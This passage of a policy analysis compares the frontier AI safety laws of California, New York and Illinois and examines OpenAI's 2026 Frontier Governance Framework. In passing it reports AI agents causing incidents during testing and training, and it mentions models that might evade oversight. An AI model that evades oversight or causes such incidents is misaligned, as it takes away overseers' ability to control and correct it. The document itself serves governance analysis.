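California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, signed amendments that aligned it with California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original bill lacked "adequate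 specificity". Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three laws very similar, except that Illinois requires audits.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Plans for more capable models | Publish and follow a framework on thresholds and safeguards, with no duty to cover a level not yet reached | Publish and follow a framework similar to California's | Same as California |
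| Internal use before release | Covered in the framework, with regular risk summaries to the state | Aligned with California's law | Same as California |
| Who checks | Attorney general, with no required audit | Department of Financial Services, with no required audit | Independent auditor every year, and the attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

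Law firms describe New York's penalties differently. The figures in the table come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and match a bill summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50. But Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives a flat cap of $1 million per violation.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) puts its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. These companies must describe how they define their thresholds and apply safeguards. But they could choose only thresholds their models have already crossed, and they don't have to estimate when their models will cross the next one. SB 53 is therefore less forward-looking than the EU Code.

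California's duties begin early in one sense, because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a large enough model, before anyone has tested it. The law measures size by counting training operations, including those used for reinforcement learning, which avoids one weakness of counting only pretraining. But the count leaves out the extra computation a model uses when it gets better results by reasoning longer about each question.

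SB 53 also covers models that a company has not released. The company must explain in its framework how it protects these models' weights, how it reviews risks before using a model extensively inside the company, and how it handles a model that evades oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public cannot read these summaries. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that lawmakers removed an earlier requirement to publish such assessments.

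The incident-reporting rules leave a larger gap. In California and Illinois, theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a thief copied a frontier model, the company might have no duty under these rules to tell the state, even though the harm could come months later. Under the EU Code, a developer normally has five days to report a serious security breach that includes the theft of weights.

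Illinois has the strongest compliance checks. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must be able to read the unredacted documents, may have no financial interest in the developer, and cannot receive a fee that depends on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law as a substitute only if that law also requires independent audits.

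The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the Act, including whether it has followed its own framework. The Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the company's thresholds are low enough or its safeguards strong enough, so a company with a weak plan could pass easily.

The penalties are also small for companies of this size. The maximum of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that SB 53 covers. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. Lawsuits and bad publicity probably deter these companies more than the money does.

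### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. It is both the framework California requires and the public summary of OpenAI's plans under the EU Code. OpenAI sets three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It sets none for harmful manipulation and calls its approach to that risk exploratory.

Before releasing a covered model, OpenAI decides which test results would suggest the model has reached a new tier, then runs the tests. If the model gets those results, staff can seek stronger evidence, such as by having experts attack the model. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. It then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and records what would invalidate that judgement.

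SB 53 penalises large developers that break their own frameworks, so some of these promises are now enforceable. California's attorney general could sue if OpenAI released a model it had judged too risky, failed to review its framework every year, or changed the framework materially without publishing the new text and its reasons within 30 days. But the most important promise would be hard to enforce, because OpenAI gives no figure for acceptable risk and does not list the safeguards that each tier requires.

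The promise to halt development of a Critical model remains in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI uses for practices that go beyond the law. Breaking only the commitments in that document would probably not violate SB 53's rule on following a framework. But OpenAI would still risk breaking the law if it falsely claimed to follow them, because California also prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

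The new framework is also vague about internal use. It covers released models and, "in some cases", internal ones that might get around oversight, but does not identify the cases. This matters because OpenAI's agents caused the July and September incidents during testing and training. The Code requires lighter tests at set points throughout a model's life, while OpenAI's summary says only that it "may from time to time" run them. A law that punishes broken promises gives companies a reason to use such wording, because a company that says only that it may run tests doesn't break a promise by skipping them.

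The top cyber tier in OpenAI's May framework has almost the same definition as the Critical level that OpenAI said Astra had reached in September. The framework has no higher tier, so OpenAI would need to add one to meet the Code's rule that at least one tier must remain unreached. It may have done so in the full version it sends to the AI Office. The rule is useful here because it requires OpenAI to think about what comes after Critical, and OpenAI's own policy doesn't require that.

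### A required plan or a required safeguard

The best argument against writing particular safeguards into law is that lawmakers would often have chosen the wrong ones. OpenAI began training its frontier models entirely offline only after the September 2026 incident, a year after California passed SB 53. A legislature that listed the best-known safeguards in 2025 might well have left out offline training, and companies would have spent time complying with the list. Anthropic, which knew its own systems far better than any lawmaker, promised ASL-4 protections in 2023 and later decided it could not provide them alone. A duty to publish and update a plan lets a developer correct such mistakes without waiting for a new law.

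One argument for fixed requirements is that they would take some of the choice about acceptable risk away from the company. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that defining an unacceptable level of risk forces people to decide how much risk they will accept. Under these laws, the company makes most of that decision itself, though people outside it would bear much of the harm if it chose badly. In a survey reported in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), between 62 and 87 percent of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits of models before release would reduce the risk effectively, and 98 percent thought such audits were technically feasible.

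The argument against fixed safeguards is much weaker when applied to fixed checks, such as an independent test before release. Such a test would be useful whatever safeguard turned out to be best, and lawmakers wouldn't need to predict the technology to require it. Illinois has moved in this direction, although its auditors review the company's compliance once a year and do not have to test each model before release. Amodei's proposed federal law would go much further by letting the government block a model.

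The EU Code offers a compromise for safeguards too. Its security rules list standard measures, but a developer may replace one with another that achieves the same purpose if it explains why. The Code also requires frameworks to be at least "state-of-the-art", so a company's standard should rise as others find better methods. This gives officials something to compare a plan against without writing the technology of 2025 into law. It works only if the AI Office has enough skilled staff to judge whether a replacement measure is really equivalent.
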